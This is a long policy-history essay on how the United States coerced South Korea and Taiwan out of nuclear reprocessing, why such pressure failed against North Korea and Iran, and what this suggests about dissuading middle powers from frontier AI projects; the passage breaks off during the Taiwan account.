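# Nuclear coercion of dependent allies and isolated adversaries, and what it suggests about dissuading middle-power AI projects

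## What it means to coerce a state out of a weapon or an AI project

In the 1970s and 1980s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, two governments it protected, to stop work that could have led to nuclear weapons, and both stopped. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite decades of sanctions and military threats. The outcome in Iran is still unresolved. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and started a longer war in late February 2026. In November international inspectors still could not locate Iran's stock of near-bomb-grade uranium, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

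A similar problem may arise with artificial intelligence. A great power might decide that another country's attempt to build AI models as capable as any in the world is dangerous, and try to persuade or threaten that country into stopping. The nuclear record is an obvious place to look for evidence of whether this could work, because it includes many attempts by powerful states to make weaker ones give up a strategic technology. It may be roughly right that pressure works on dependent allies and fails on isolated enemies, but that conclusion rests on four cases that differ in many ways. There is even less evidence about AI. Governments have used access to chips and cloud computing to apply pressure since 2022, but much of what else they might do exists only as proposals.

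### Threats, and the promises that go with them

Coercion means using threats, with or without promises, to change what another state does. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He kept the word "deterrence" for a threat meant to keep a state from starting something, and proposed "compellence" for a threat meant to make it act, which in nuclear disputes usually means stopping or undoing something it has begun. The Symington Amendment, a 1976 US law, is a deterrent because it threatens to cut off aid to countries that import uranium-enrichment equipment without full international inspection. A government that never orders the equipment loses no aid under it. Demanding that North Korea hand over bombs it already has is compellence, as Pauly notes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*.

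Schelling gave several reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence. A state that deters can set up its threat and wait for the other side to act, but a state that compels usually has to start doing something painful and keep it up until the target gives way, so it must choose pressure that it can bear to sustain. It also has to set a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The demand itself can be unclear, because "go back" does not specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear enough. A government told to end a weapons programme may reasonably wonder whether closing one plant is enough or whether it must also scrap the reactor and disperse the scientists.

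A country that never began a bomb programme can also say it never wanted one, but a country that tears down a plant under threat submits in front of its own public and its rivals. The threat therefore makes it harder for the country to do what the coercer wants.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States tried deterrence first and then compellence. It warned against putting missiles in Cuba, but the warnings failed. President Kennedy then had to get the missiles out, which took a naval blockade and a public ultimatum. Schelling thought Kennedy was lucky to have found a compellent move with some of the qualities of a deterrent, because once the ships were in place, the US Navy could stay where it was and Soviet captains had to choose whether to sail on.

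Deterrence and compellence overlap, and much of the history of nuclear coercion falls in the overlap. Schelling noted that a threat meant to stop an activity already under way partly resembles compellence, especially in its timing, but that "how much" to demand is less of a problem when the activity is discrete. Asking a government to cancel an order for a plant is therefore a smaller demand than asking it to surrender an arsenal.

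He also described how a state can compel an ally by withholding support instead of threatening force. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and they left. Withholding supplies gave them no attack to resist. A patron, meaning a great power that a weaker state relies on for its defence, can put similar pressure on a client with a nuclear programme.

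*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), collects the published estimates of how often threats succeed. The estimates are 18, 29 or 31 per cent for US threats, depending on how one counts, and 36 per cent for the compellent demands of stronger states generally. These figures are consistent with Schelling's argument but don't prove it, because there is no matching success rate for deterrence. Nobody can count the programmes that governments never started because they feared the consequences.

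Pauly attributes the poor record to coercers' neglect of assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not be punished or abandoned anyway. Schelling had already pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" only works if the listener also believes "and if you stop, I won't". After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Over the following years its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, so he saw little reason to put up with the inspectors. In the 1980s South Africa's white-minority government likewise expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about its bombs.

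Pauly argues that coercion has an inherent problem, which he calls the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may have other unmet demands, another hostile state may attack for its own reasons, and a confession may expose misdeeds that bring new threats. This seems persuasive for the cases he studies, but none of them (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) is a US ally. The punishment an ally fears is mostly abandonment, so it needs a promise that its patron will keep defending it. A patron that threatens to leave in order to stop a bomb programme also reminds the ally why it might want a bomb.

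### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of making a simple nuclear weapon is usually getting the material, and there are two ways to do it.

Only about 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, now usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Power reactors commonly run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, defines high-enriched uranium as 20 per cent or more uranium-235, and weapons-grade material is around 90 per cent.

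These percentages understate how far a country has got towards weapons-grade uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 4 per cent means removing about 825 of the other atoms. Going on to 60 per cent removes some 163 more, and going from 60 to 90 removes about 4. This is why the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) describes Iran's 60 per cent uranium as a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high-enriched form as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb. Iran's last verified stock of 440.9 kilograms, if all of it was at 60 per cent, contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This agrees with the agency's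 public warning of up to ten weapons.

The other route is reprocessing. Inside a reactor, some of the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity.

The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has built and tested everything else. It would take one to three months from spent fuel, one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days from plutonium metal. A reprocessing plant therefore removes most of the warning time other governments would have, which is why a reactor alone worries them much less than a reactor with a reprocessing plant nearby. Reprocessing was the main issue in South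 Korea and Taiwan, enrichment is the main issue in Iran, and North Korea has used both.

### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors can see

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. Suppliers may not sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under inspection.

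Two articles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty matter a good deal for coercion. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing as such. A government can get most of the way to a bomb legally, or hedge by giving up the weapon while keeping the skills and facilities to build one later. When the United States pressed South Korea over a reprocessing plant, it was asking for more than the treaty required. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

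Inspection is essentially bookkeeping backed by visits, cameras and seals. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract for non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material has not gone missing. For a long time it concentrated on what governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under such an agreement, and the programme's discovery, along with events in North Korea, persuaded the IAEA that it had to look for undeclared work as well. The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary add-on that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

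Inspectors cannot stop a programme, but they let a coercer check whether the target has complied and let the target prove that it has. Both functions have broken down in Iran, which has kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites since June 2025, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran says it owes no full inspection while the United States threatens to attack it, which is another example of the assurance problem.

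### What a frontier AI project needs

A frontier AI project is an effort to train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. It needs compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), skilled staff, data, money and electricity.

Lawmakers have begun to define frontier AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in a real training run. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $30,000 a chip, the hardware would cost close to $900 million, not counting buildings, and with cooling and networking it would draw roughly 40 megawatts. Newer chips would lower these figures, but the figures cover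 only a single run at the legal threshold, and a developer also pays for failed runs, experiments and serving the finished model to users.

A rich middle-sized country could find that money and electricity. Staff are scarcer, because few people have run training at this scale, but they can move or work remotely. Data is the least promising input for an outside state to withhold, because so much of it is public text and code.

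Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips that developers outside China buy, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Google and Amazon, also American, design their own chips. The main alternative to these American designs is Huawei, whose chips are made in China. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and the fast memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Taiwan and South Korea, the two governments that Washington once talked out of reprocessing, are now central to this supply chain. A country without its own chips can rent access to them through the cloud, but American companies dominate that business too.

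### Which states count as middle powers

For the AI comparison, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with the means to try to build advanced AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition. They cite the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht, who uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. They themselves count a jurisdiction as a middle power if it hosts no frontier developer, by the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, but its market, regional weight or laws still influence how companies deploy AI. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because of their draft legislation. France and Canada are borderline because each has a company that trains general-purpose models (Mistral AI and Cohere), but both companies fall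 below the threshold on estimated compute.

That test makes sense for a study of regulation, but it would bias a study of coercion. A country that defied pressure and trained a frontier model would drop out of the category once it succeeded, leaving only the countries that gave up or never tried. Defining the group by whether a country has the means to train a frontier model avoids this problem, though there will be some disagreement about which countries qualify.

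### Three conditions and two rival explanations

Three conditions might explain why some states yielded and others did not. The most straightforward is economic dependence, since a state has more to fear from a cut-off if it would lose export markets, loans or reactor fuel. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, add that this works only if the target cannot make up the loss elsewhere, so the coercer has to be strong relative to other great powers as well as to the target. Alliance ties let a patron threaten to withdraw protection, or offer to meet the security need that made the bomb attractive. Regime insecurity, the fear among rulers that foreign or domestic enemies will remove them, should make a state less likely to yield, because sanctions relief is of little use to a leader who thinks disarmament will end in his overthrow.

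These conditions mostly occur together in the contrast between dependent allies and isolated adversaries. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for both trade and defence, so we cannot tell which tie led them to give up their weapons programmes. Their rulers were also insecure, because neighbours claimed their territory. Other cases help to separate the conditions, since France was an American ally and Pakistan took American aid, but both built bombs.

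Two other explanations have little to do with what kind of state the target is. One is timing. When Washington objected to South Korea's reprocessing plant, the plant was still only a contract with a French firm, while the demand on North Korea today is to dismantle a working arsenal. If Schelling was right, that difference alone could explain much of the contrast. For an AI project, acting early would mean acting before the chips arrive. Once a model is finished, its owners can copy the file, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify that they had deleted every copy.

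The other is whether outside suppliers went along. When the United States negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were both willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, and Anderson and colleagues report that Washington had to settle for a non-binding statement of intent. If Washington denied chips to a middle power, that country would presumably turn to Huawei, and the outcome would depend partly on how many chips China could spare.

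## South Korea gives up a reprocessing plant, 1970–1981

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled the country since the early 1960s, objected strongly, but the troops left in 1971. According to the State Department's official history, *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIX, Part 1*, the withdrawal did only limited damage to goodwill between the two governments. It seems to have damaged Park's confidence in the alliance much more. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified papers, cites the historian Se Young Jang's finding that the withdrawal was a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons. The Americans had also reacted cautiously to crises with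 North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and Park came to think they might abandon him if their wider interests required it.

Park responded with the 890 Project, a secret nuclear weapons programme. Its exact start date is uncertain, partly because Park's own papers may not have survived. Choi (2013) reports in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* that Park ordered the official in charge of the defence industry to secure weapons technology in early 1972. South Korea's atomic energy institute opened talks with France about reprocessing that October, according to a chronology from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The CIA later dated Park's authorisation of the programme to late 1974. The 1972 and 1974 dates could both be right if he sought equipment before committing to a weapon.

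Events in 1975 gave Park more reason to hurry. In March, South Korean troops found North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone. In April, South Vietnam, which had also relied on American protection, collapsed. Kim Il-sung also went to Beijing that year to ask for support against South Korea, which the Chinese refused. Choi points out that the United States kept about 600 nuclear weapons in South Korea at the time, so Park had no military need for a handful of his own as long as the Americans stayed, but Park doubted that they would.

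### How the Americans found out

In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported, with little hard evidence, a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. By November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff had much more evidence. President Park Chung Hee had let Korean reporters know that his scientists were under orders to produce atomic bombs by 1977, and his government was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. Kissinger's staff thought South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke its safeguards obligations. An intelligence study in January 1975 gave a looser estimate of a bomb and a missile to carry it within ten years.

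In March 1975 the State Department decided to discourage South Korea's weapons effort and to block any nuclear explosive or delivery system as far as it could. Richard Sneider, the ambassador in Seoul, agreed with the aim but thought the plan too timid. He advised against "pussy-footing" and wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach. His superiors preferred to first establish what rights the United States already had over South Korea's nuclear fuel, and only then ask Park's government to give up the French plant.

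Canada moved faster. In May 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device made using a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the Canadian government was facing criticism at home for the sale. On 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister told his South Korean counterpart that Canada would export its CANDU power reactor only if South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Eleven days later South Korea's ambassador in Ottawa reported to Park that the reactor could yield material for three to six nuclear missiles a year, but that secret production would be impossible if the United States restricted the uranium supply. South Korea ratified the treaty in April. The Canadians told the US embassy that Park had decided to ratify largely because of their pressure over the reactor sale.

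Ratification did not end the 890 Project, and Choi writes that Park never expected it to. The treaty permits reprocessing under inspection, so he could join it and still buy the plant. He would not have had to break or leave the treaty until the last step.

### What the United States, Canada and France could withhold

South Korea wanted nuclear electricity much more urgently than it wanted reprocessing, and it depended on foreign reactors, fuel and financing. Its first American-built reactor, Kori-1, needed a fuel shipment in August 1975, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to license. The State Department planned to recommend the licence once South Korea accepted that the two countries' nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors. South Korea accepted in July. Two White House staff members admitted in a memo that reading a veto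 into the agreement was a "tortured interpretation".

Canada obtained a similar veto over fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors. With both vetoes in place, the French plant could not have lawfully processed any spent fuel unless South Korea bought reactors from another supplier.

Washington's greatest financial leverage came from the financing for Kori-2, the second American reactor. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a State Department memo by Habib, Vest and Lord from the summer of 1975, lists a $132 million loan from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, and $117 million in other credits and guarantees. In June, the chairman of the responsible House subcommittee had written to the bank that his panel would probably find the financing "most inadvisable" unless South Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its own exclusive control. Senators had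 expressed similar concerns. Diplomats could therefore warn the South Koreans that Congress was likely to block the money, without threatening to block it themselves. The warning was also more believable because even a sympathetic ambassador could do nothing if a committee objected.

France's attitude made the effort possible. In talks in London, the French representative, Bertrand Goldschmidt, told American officials that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided the French firm Saint-Gobain recovered its costs of about $4 million. The Americans then could not work out who should pay. The White House staff feared that Congress would see a direct payment to France as a bribe, and they could not compensate South Korea through military aid because the South Koreans were already unhappy that the aid was shrinking. Habib and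 colleagues thought the sum too small to matter next to credits worth some sixty times as much.

### The forecasts of July 1975

Kissinger did not approve the approach at once. His diplomats guessed that he was reluctant to press an ally that already doubted American support. His White House staff also had misgivings about the State Department's plan, but they worried more about whether its effects would last. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo of 8 July 1975, Lodal and Elliott predicted that South Korean officials could probably be persuaded to defer the plant if pursuing it put the reactors they needed at risk. But they were "pessimistic about longer term prospects", because the reasons for wanting a bomb would remain and South Korea could find another supplier or build its own plant. They also complained that the State Department's paper assumed the nuclear question had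 no bearing on the defence relationship.

Even the diplomats who favoured the approach expected Park to continue his programme. They thought the approach would complicate his work, probably making it slower and more secret. In 1975 they wanted only to stop one reprocessing plant, and in August Kissinger let them try.

Later in July, Lodal and Elliott added that the South Koreans "undoubtedly have their limits". South Korea had already ratified the treaty and accepted the American veto over fuel, so asking it to give up a plant that the treaty allowed might go too far.

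### Two refusals

Sneider put the request to the minister of science and technology in August and got a cool reception. The minister said the plant was a "learning tool". The country's atomic scientists, many of whom had trained in the United States, asked what right the Americans had to keep South Korea out of a legitimate part of the nuclear industry. They offered to let American inspectors in.

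The deputy prime minister then warned Sneider that pressing further would lead to a serious confrontation with Park. Senior officials had not yet told Park of the American request because they were so afraid of his reaction. On 4 September Sneider, who had wanted a direct approach in the spring, telegraphed the State Department (1975) that he was reluctant to force a confrontation. He argued that the South Koreans were still a long way from a weapon, and that the United States could watch the plant and would have other chances to interfere. He proposed to wait for the official reply and then look for a compromise.

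The acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, replied on 8 September that South Korea would not cancel the plant. He said it was for study and research, and that cancelling would ruin South Korea's credibility with France. He added that Japan was building a much larger reprocessing plant and had not even ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sneider answered that the refusal was putting the Kori-2 loan at risk, and perhaps all future American support for South Korea's nuclear power programme.

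The South Koreans' best argument was the comparison with Japan, and Sneider reported that they resented being treated differently. American officials replied that Japan had a bigger nuclear industry, had made its plans years earlier and did not share a fortified border with North Korea. The last point was reasonable, but it amounted to telling an ally that it couldn't have a reprocessing plant partly because it was in more danger than Japan.

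In October, South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, told Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. Ingersoll's side replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran continuously for a year. Inspectors now count 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, and 20 would be enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and said that cancellation might be necessary if the Americans insisted. But on 23 October Lho again told Sneider that South Korea could not cancel the contract "at this stage".

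### Did officials threaten the alliance itself?

After two refusals, the Americans had to decide how much more to risk. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger dated 18 November, detected "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position. They thought Park expected the Americans to eventually back down and give him the loan. They also worried that he might be right to think he had alternatives, because French companies had begun discussing reactor sales in Seoul. If South Korea could buy French reactors, it had less to fear from losing American ones.

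Sneider wanted to ask Park for a delay of two or three years and indicate that the United States understood his interest in having nuclear weapons eventually. He also wanted to offer talks on what would happen if American nuclear protection ever ended. The diplomats in Washington rejected this approach because it would appear to condone the weapons programme. They preferred a firmer demand for cancellation, with a five-year moratorium in reserve to let Park save face.

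The bureau responsible for scientific affairs had doubts about the firmer demand. Its officials thought Park might not have decided to build a weapon and might only want the ability to build one later. They questioned how far the United States could legitimately press a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to abandon a small plant that had a plausible peaceful use. The other bureaus replied that the plant was essential for a weapon whatever Park had decided. Their reply may be the strongest point in the exchange, since reprocessing would have brought South Korea closer to a bomb in either case.

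Habib and Lord assured Kissinger that their approach did not involve "threats to our political and security relationship". But in the talking points they attached, the ambassador was to tell the South Koreans that if others believed South Korea could separate plutonium independently, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The only definite penalties in the talking points concerned nuclear cooperation. The United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Kori-2 credits and refuse permission to reprocess American fuel. It might also cut back future government cooperation on nuclear energy.

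The ambassador's instructions therefore contained a warning about the alliance, phrased as a prediction, and a threat about the reactor money. Nobody in these papers proposed telling Park that the troops would leave if he kept the plant. Park might not have distinguished the warning from such a threat, since he had watched one American division go home and then seen Saigon fall. An open threat to withdraw would also have faced the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes.

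Officials may have been blunter in person. When Burr published his collection in 2017, records of several important meetings were still wholly or partly closed, including one between Park and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in August 1975.

### Cancellation in January 1976

Kissinger approved the stronger demand on 2 December, while travelling with President Ford in China. He authorised approaching the prime minister first, and Park only if that failed.

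His officials also asked for help abroad. *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975) sets out what the State Department planned to tell each government. It would tell Canada that South Korea had a secret weapons programme, and ask it to join in demanding cancellation and to consider using its own reactor sales and credits as leverage. It would share the same intelligence with France, but ask it only to keep holding off on carrying out the contract. Some officials had wanted to ask France to cancel the sale, but others thought France would refuse and would take the request as a sign of American weakness. In the end, South Korea withdrew and France let it, so the French government never had to break its commitment.

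Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December. The embassy reported that Philip Habib, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, met Park in Seoul the next day and afterwards raised the plant with Park's chief aide. On 10 December, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" if the purchase went ahead, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the cable.

The South Koreans then began to ask what they would get in return, and a vice minister wanted detailed answers about how far the United States would expand peaceful nuclear cooperation. In *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a telegram of 19 December, the State Department told Sneider that this might be the first sign of a change of mind, or an attempt to extract promises while merely postponing the plant. He was to insist that South Korea decide to cancel the plant before he discussed details. South Korea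 could then expect help with making reactor fuel, and Sneider could offer its leaders something to save face if they needed it. If South Korea went ahead with the plant, it would put at risk both the offer and the "mutuality of interest" between the two countries, which is about as close as the written instructions come to a threat against the alliance.

On 5 January 1976 Sneider advised that the United States could stop the programme without humiliating Park, and nine days later he reported progress. According to a June 1978 CIA study, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the negotiations with France that month to avoid friction with the United States. Yoon's *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008), drawing on South Korean diplomatic papers released three decades after the events, also reports that Park gave up in early 1976 because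 of strong American opposition. Kissinger and Canada's foreign minister agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow".

### Carter's withdrawal plan and the settlement of 1981

Kissinger was too optimistic, because although Park gave up the plant in January 1976, he did not suspend the whole weapons programme until December, again under heavy American pressure. The CIA found in 1978 that some of the work had continued even after that. Lodal and Elliott, and the diplomats whose plan they criticised, had predicted roughly this outcome. Park hedged by keeping his scientists and a growing nuclear power industry.

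Park's motive for seeking a bomb also soon returned. Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 determined to reduce American forces in South Korea, and Park and many of Carter's own advisers resisted, according to the History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. In 1975 Park had said publicly that South Korea would use its nuclear option if the United States removed its nuclear protection. Carter was not proposing to remove that protection, but his plan to bring the ground troops home could hardly reassure Park, who had started a bomb programme after the last withdrawal. It is less clear what Park ordered in response. Carter suspended most of the withdrawal in 1979, and that October the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot Park dead.

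Chun Doo-hwan, another general, seized power in the months that followed. In February 1981, within two weeks of taking office, President Reagan received him in Washington and told him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground troops. The invitation itself was valuable to Chun, whose soldiers had killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju the previous year. Around the same time, his government reorganised the atomic energy institute and removed "atomic" from its name. Historians generally treat these events as the bargain that ended the weapons programme. The promise about troops was public, but historians mostly infer the nuclear side of the bargain from what Chun did.

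Chun gave up South Korea's nuclear weapons programme even though he was an insecure ruler, and frightened regimes might be expected to keep such programmes. He needed foreign recognition and American soldiers, and the United States, which was asking him to give up the programme, could provide both.

### Was Park coerced, reassured or bargaining?

The sequence of events in 1975 suggests that coercion worked. South Korea refused twice when the Americans mainly asked, then reversed itself within about six weeks of a firm threat to the Kori-2 credits and a warning about the wider relationship. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, similarly finds across several countries that governments are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing when they regard their relationship with the United States as vital and believe that fuel-making would endanger it. Park's government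 fits that description well.

Choi puts more weight on reassurance. He writes that the Ford administration decided to keep its forces in East Asia and offered more economic and military support, and that Park chose this over a bomb of his own. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because in July 1975 the White House staff wrote that the United States could not give the long-term nuclear guarantees South Korea felt it needed, and the diplomats rejected Sneider's proposal to discuss South Korea's fears with Park directly. The incentives in the December instructions were mostly reactor fuel and training. Reassurance better explains the years after 1976, when the danger of a revived programme rose with Carter's plan and fell with Reagan's promise. This agrees with the political scientist Alexander Lanoszka's view that alliances are better at preventing bomb programmes than at ending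 them.

Choi also describes the programme as a "trump card" that Park's government played in negotiations with the United States. There is some evidence for this. Park talked to journalists about bombs even though the programme was secret, and his officials asked about compensation as soon as they began to yield. But he had hidden the 890 Project for several years before the Americans detected it, so he could not have used it to bargain during that time. The State Department also refused to discuss terms until South Korea agreed to cancel. It seems more likely that Park wanted at least the option of a weapon and, when the consequences of continuing became too serious, tried to get something for giving up the plant.

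This evidence can't separate the effect of South Korea's economic dependence from that of its military dependence, because the Americans used both in the same conversations. The papers do show that the Americans were willing to put a figure on the economic pressure but not on the military pressure. They also show that the outcome depended heavily on France and Canada. If France had insisted on its contract, or had sold South Korea reactors whose fuel was not subject to an American or Canadian veto, withholding $249 million would have given Park a reason to change suppliers.

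## Taiwan under repeated US pressure, 1966–1988

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had lost the mainland to the communists in 1949 and now ruled only Taiwan, doubted that American nuclear forces would hold off a nuclear-armed China. The military's Chungshan Institute drew up a plan called the Hsin Chu Program. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the institute wanted to buy a heavy-water reactor, a plant to make heavy water and a plant to separate plutonium. A heavy-water reactor is a good source of plutonium and can run on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need to buy enriched fuel.

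The United States knew about the effort by 1966. That June, a history professor with contacts among Taiwan's security officials told the American embassy that Chiang was personally driving it (Burr 1999, *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*). The embassy later urged Washington to stop the German firm Siemens from selling a reactor to Taiwan. The State Department declined, saying it had no good reason to object if the IAEA inspected the reactor.

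Chiang's own science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, did more to stop the Siemens deal. He came back from the United States in 1967 and found the Defence Ministry asking for $12 million a year for twelve years, when Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves were only a few tens of millions. Wu (1988) reprinted his July 1967 report in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country’s “Nuclear Energy” Policies*. In the report he argued that the ministry had underestimated the cost, that Taiwan had too few scientists, and that a plutonium plant would make other countries suspect a weapons programme. He recommended building only a reactor, under a civilian committee. In 1988 he added that a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely, and that he had been sure the United States would find out and intervene. He wrote this after the United States had intervened, and it is hard to know how much of it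 Chiang heard in 1967.

Chiang accepted Wu's report and dropped the Siemens package, but the military kept looking for the same equipment elsewhere. In 1969 the government ordered a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor from Canada. The Taiwan Research Reactor started up in 1973. It was the same model that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 explosion. It stood at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, an officially civilian body that the military controlled. The institute's scientists built a small reprocessing laboratory, the "hot lab", with parts from American, French, German and other suppliers. In 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

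Taiwan also tried to buy a full-sized reprocessing plant. The Nixon administration refused to sell one in 1969. In late 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that a German firm was discussing a sale, and the United States protested in Bonn and Taipei. The firm withdrew in February 1973 under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. The next day Taiwan's foreign minister announced that his government had decided not to buy. By October the Americans had learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies.

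### A bomb on demand

Taiwan's leaders wanted to be able to make a nuclear weapon quickly if they decided they needed one, but they did not plan to build an arsenal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, explains that they ruled out a full-scale test early on because the island was too small for an underground explosion and a test at sea was politically impossible. Their scientists worked with computer simulations and high explosives instead. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become capable of producing weapons within three to six months, about as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack.

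This hedging was more dangerous than keeping some reactors and trained staff, because the scientists were secretly working on the weapon itself. But the timetable depended on reprocessing, and Taiwan had only a small laboratory for that.

The plan also let officials say, without quite lying, that they did not intend to build nuclear weapons. Early in 1977 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, said that Taiwan had the capability to make nuclear weapons but did not intend to. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, objected, and Chiang agreed to stop mentioning the capability.

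### The pledge of September 1976

In mid-1976 American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Rudolph Rometsch, the head of IAEA safeguards, inspected the reactor and nearby facilities and also became worried about secret reprocessing work. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007), a second collection of declassified papers, shows that by September the State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology. The department demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan.

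Burr's summary of this protest mentions no specific penalty. But an American team had told Taiwan's foreign minister in 1973 that suspicious work would put nuclear cooperation at risk, so his government could probably guess the penalty. On 12 September it promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Unger then saw Premier Chiang, who tried to blur the issue before giving the specific assurance Unger wanted. The cabinet publicly repeated the promise a few days later.

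When Unger said that the Americans would keep watching, Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Unger worried that resident experts would suggest a lack of confidence in the IAEA, so he proposed periodic visits by American teams instead. The first team arrived in January 1977.

### The demands of January to April 1977

By then, the State Department had heard that the nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing, less than four months after the pledge. The visiting team concluded that much of the institute's work was more relevant to explosives than to electricity. When its members explained the new American restrictions, the institute's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes".

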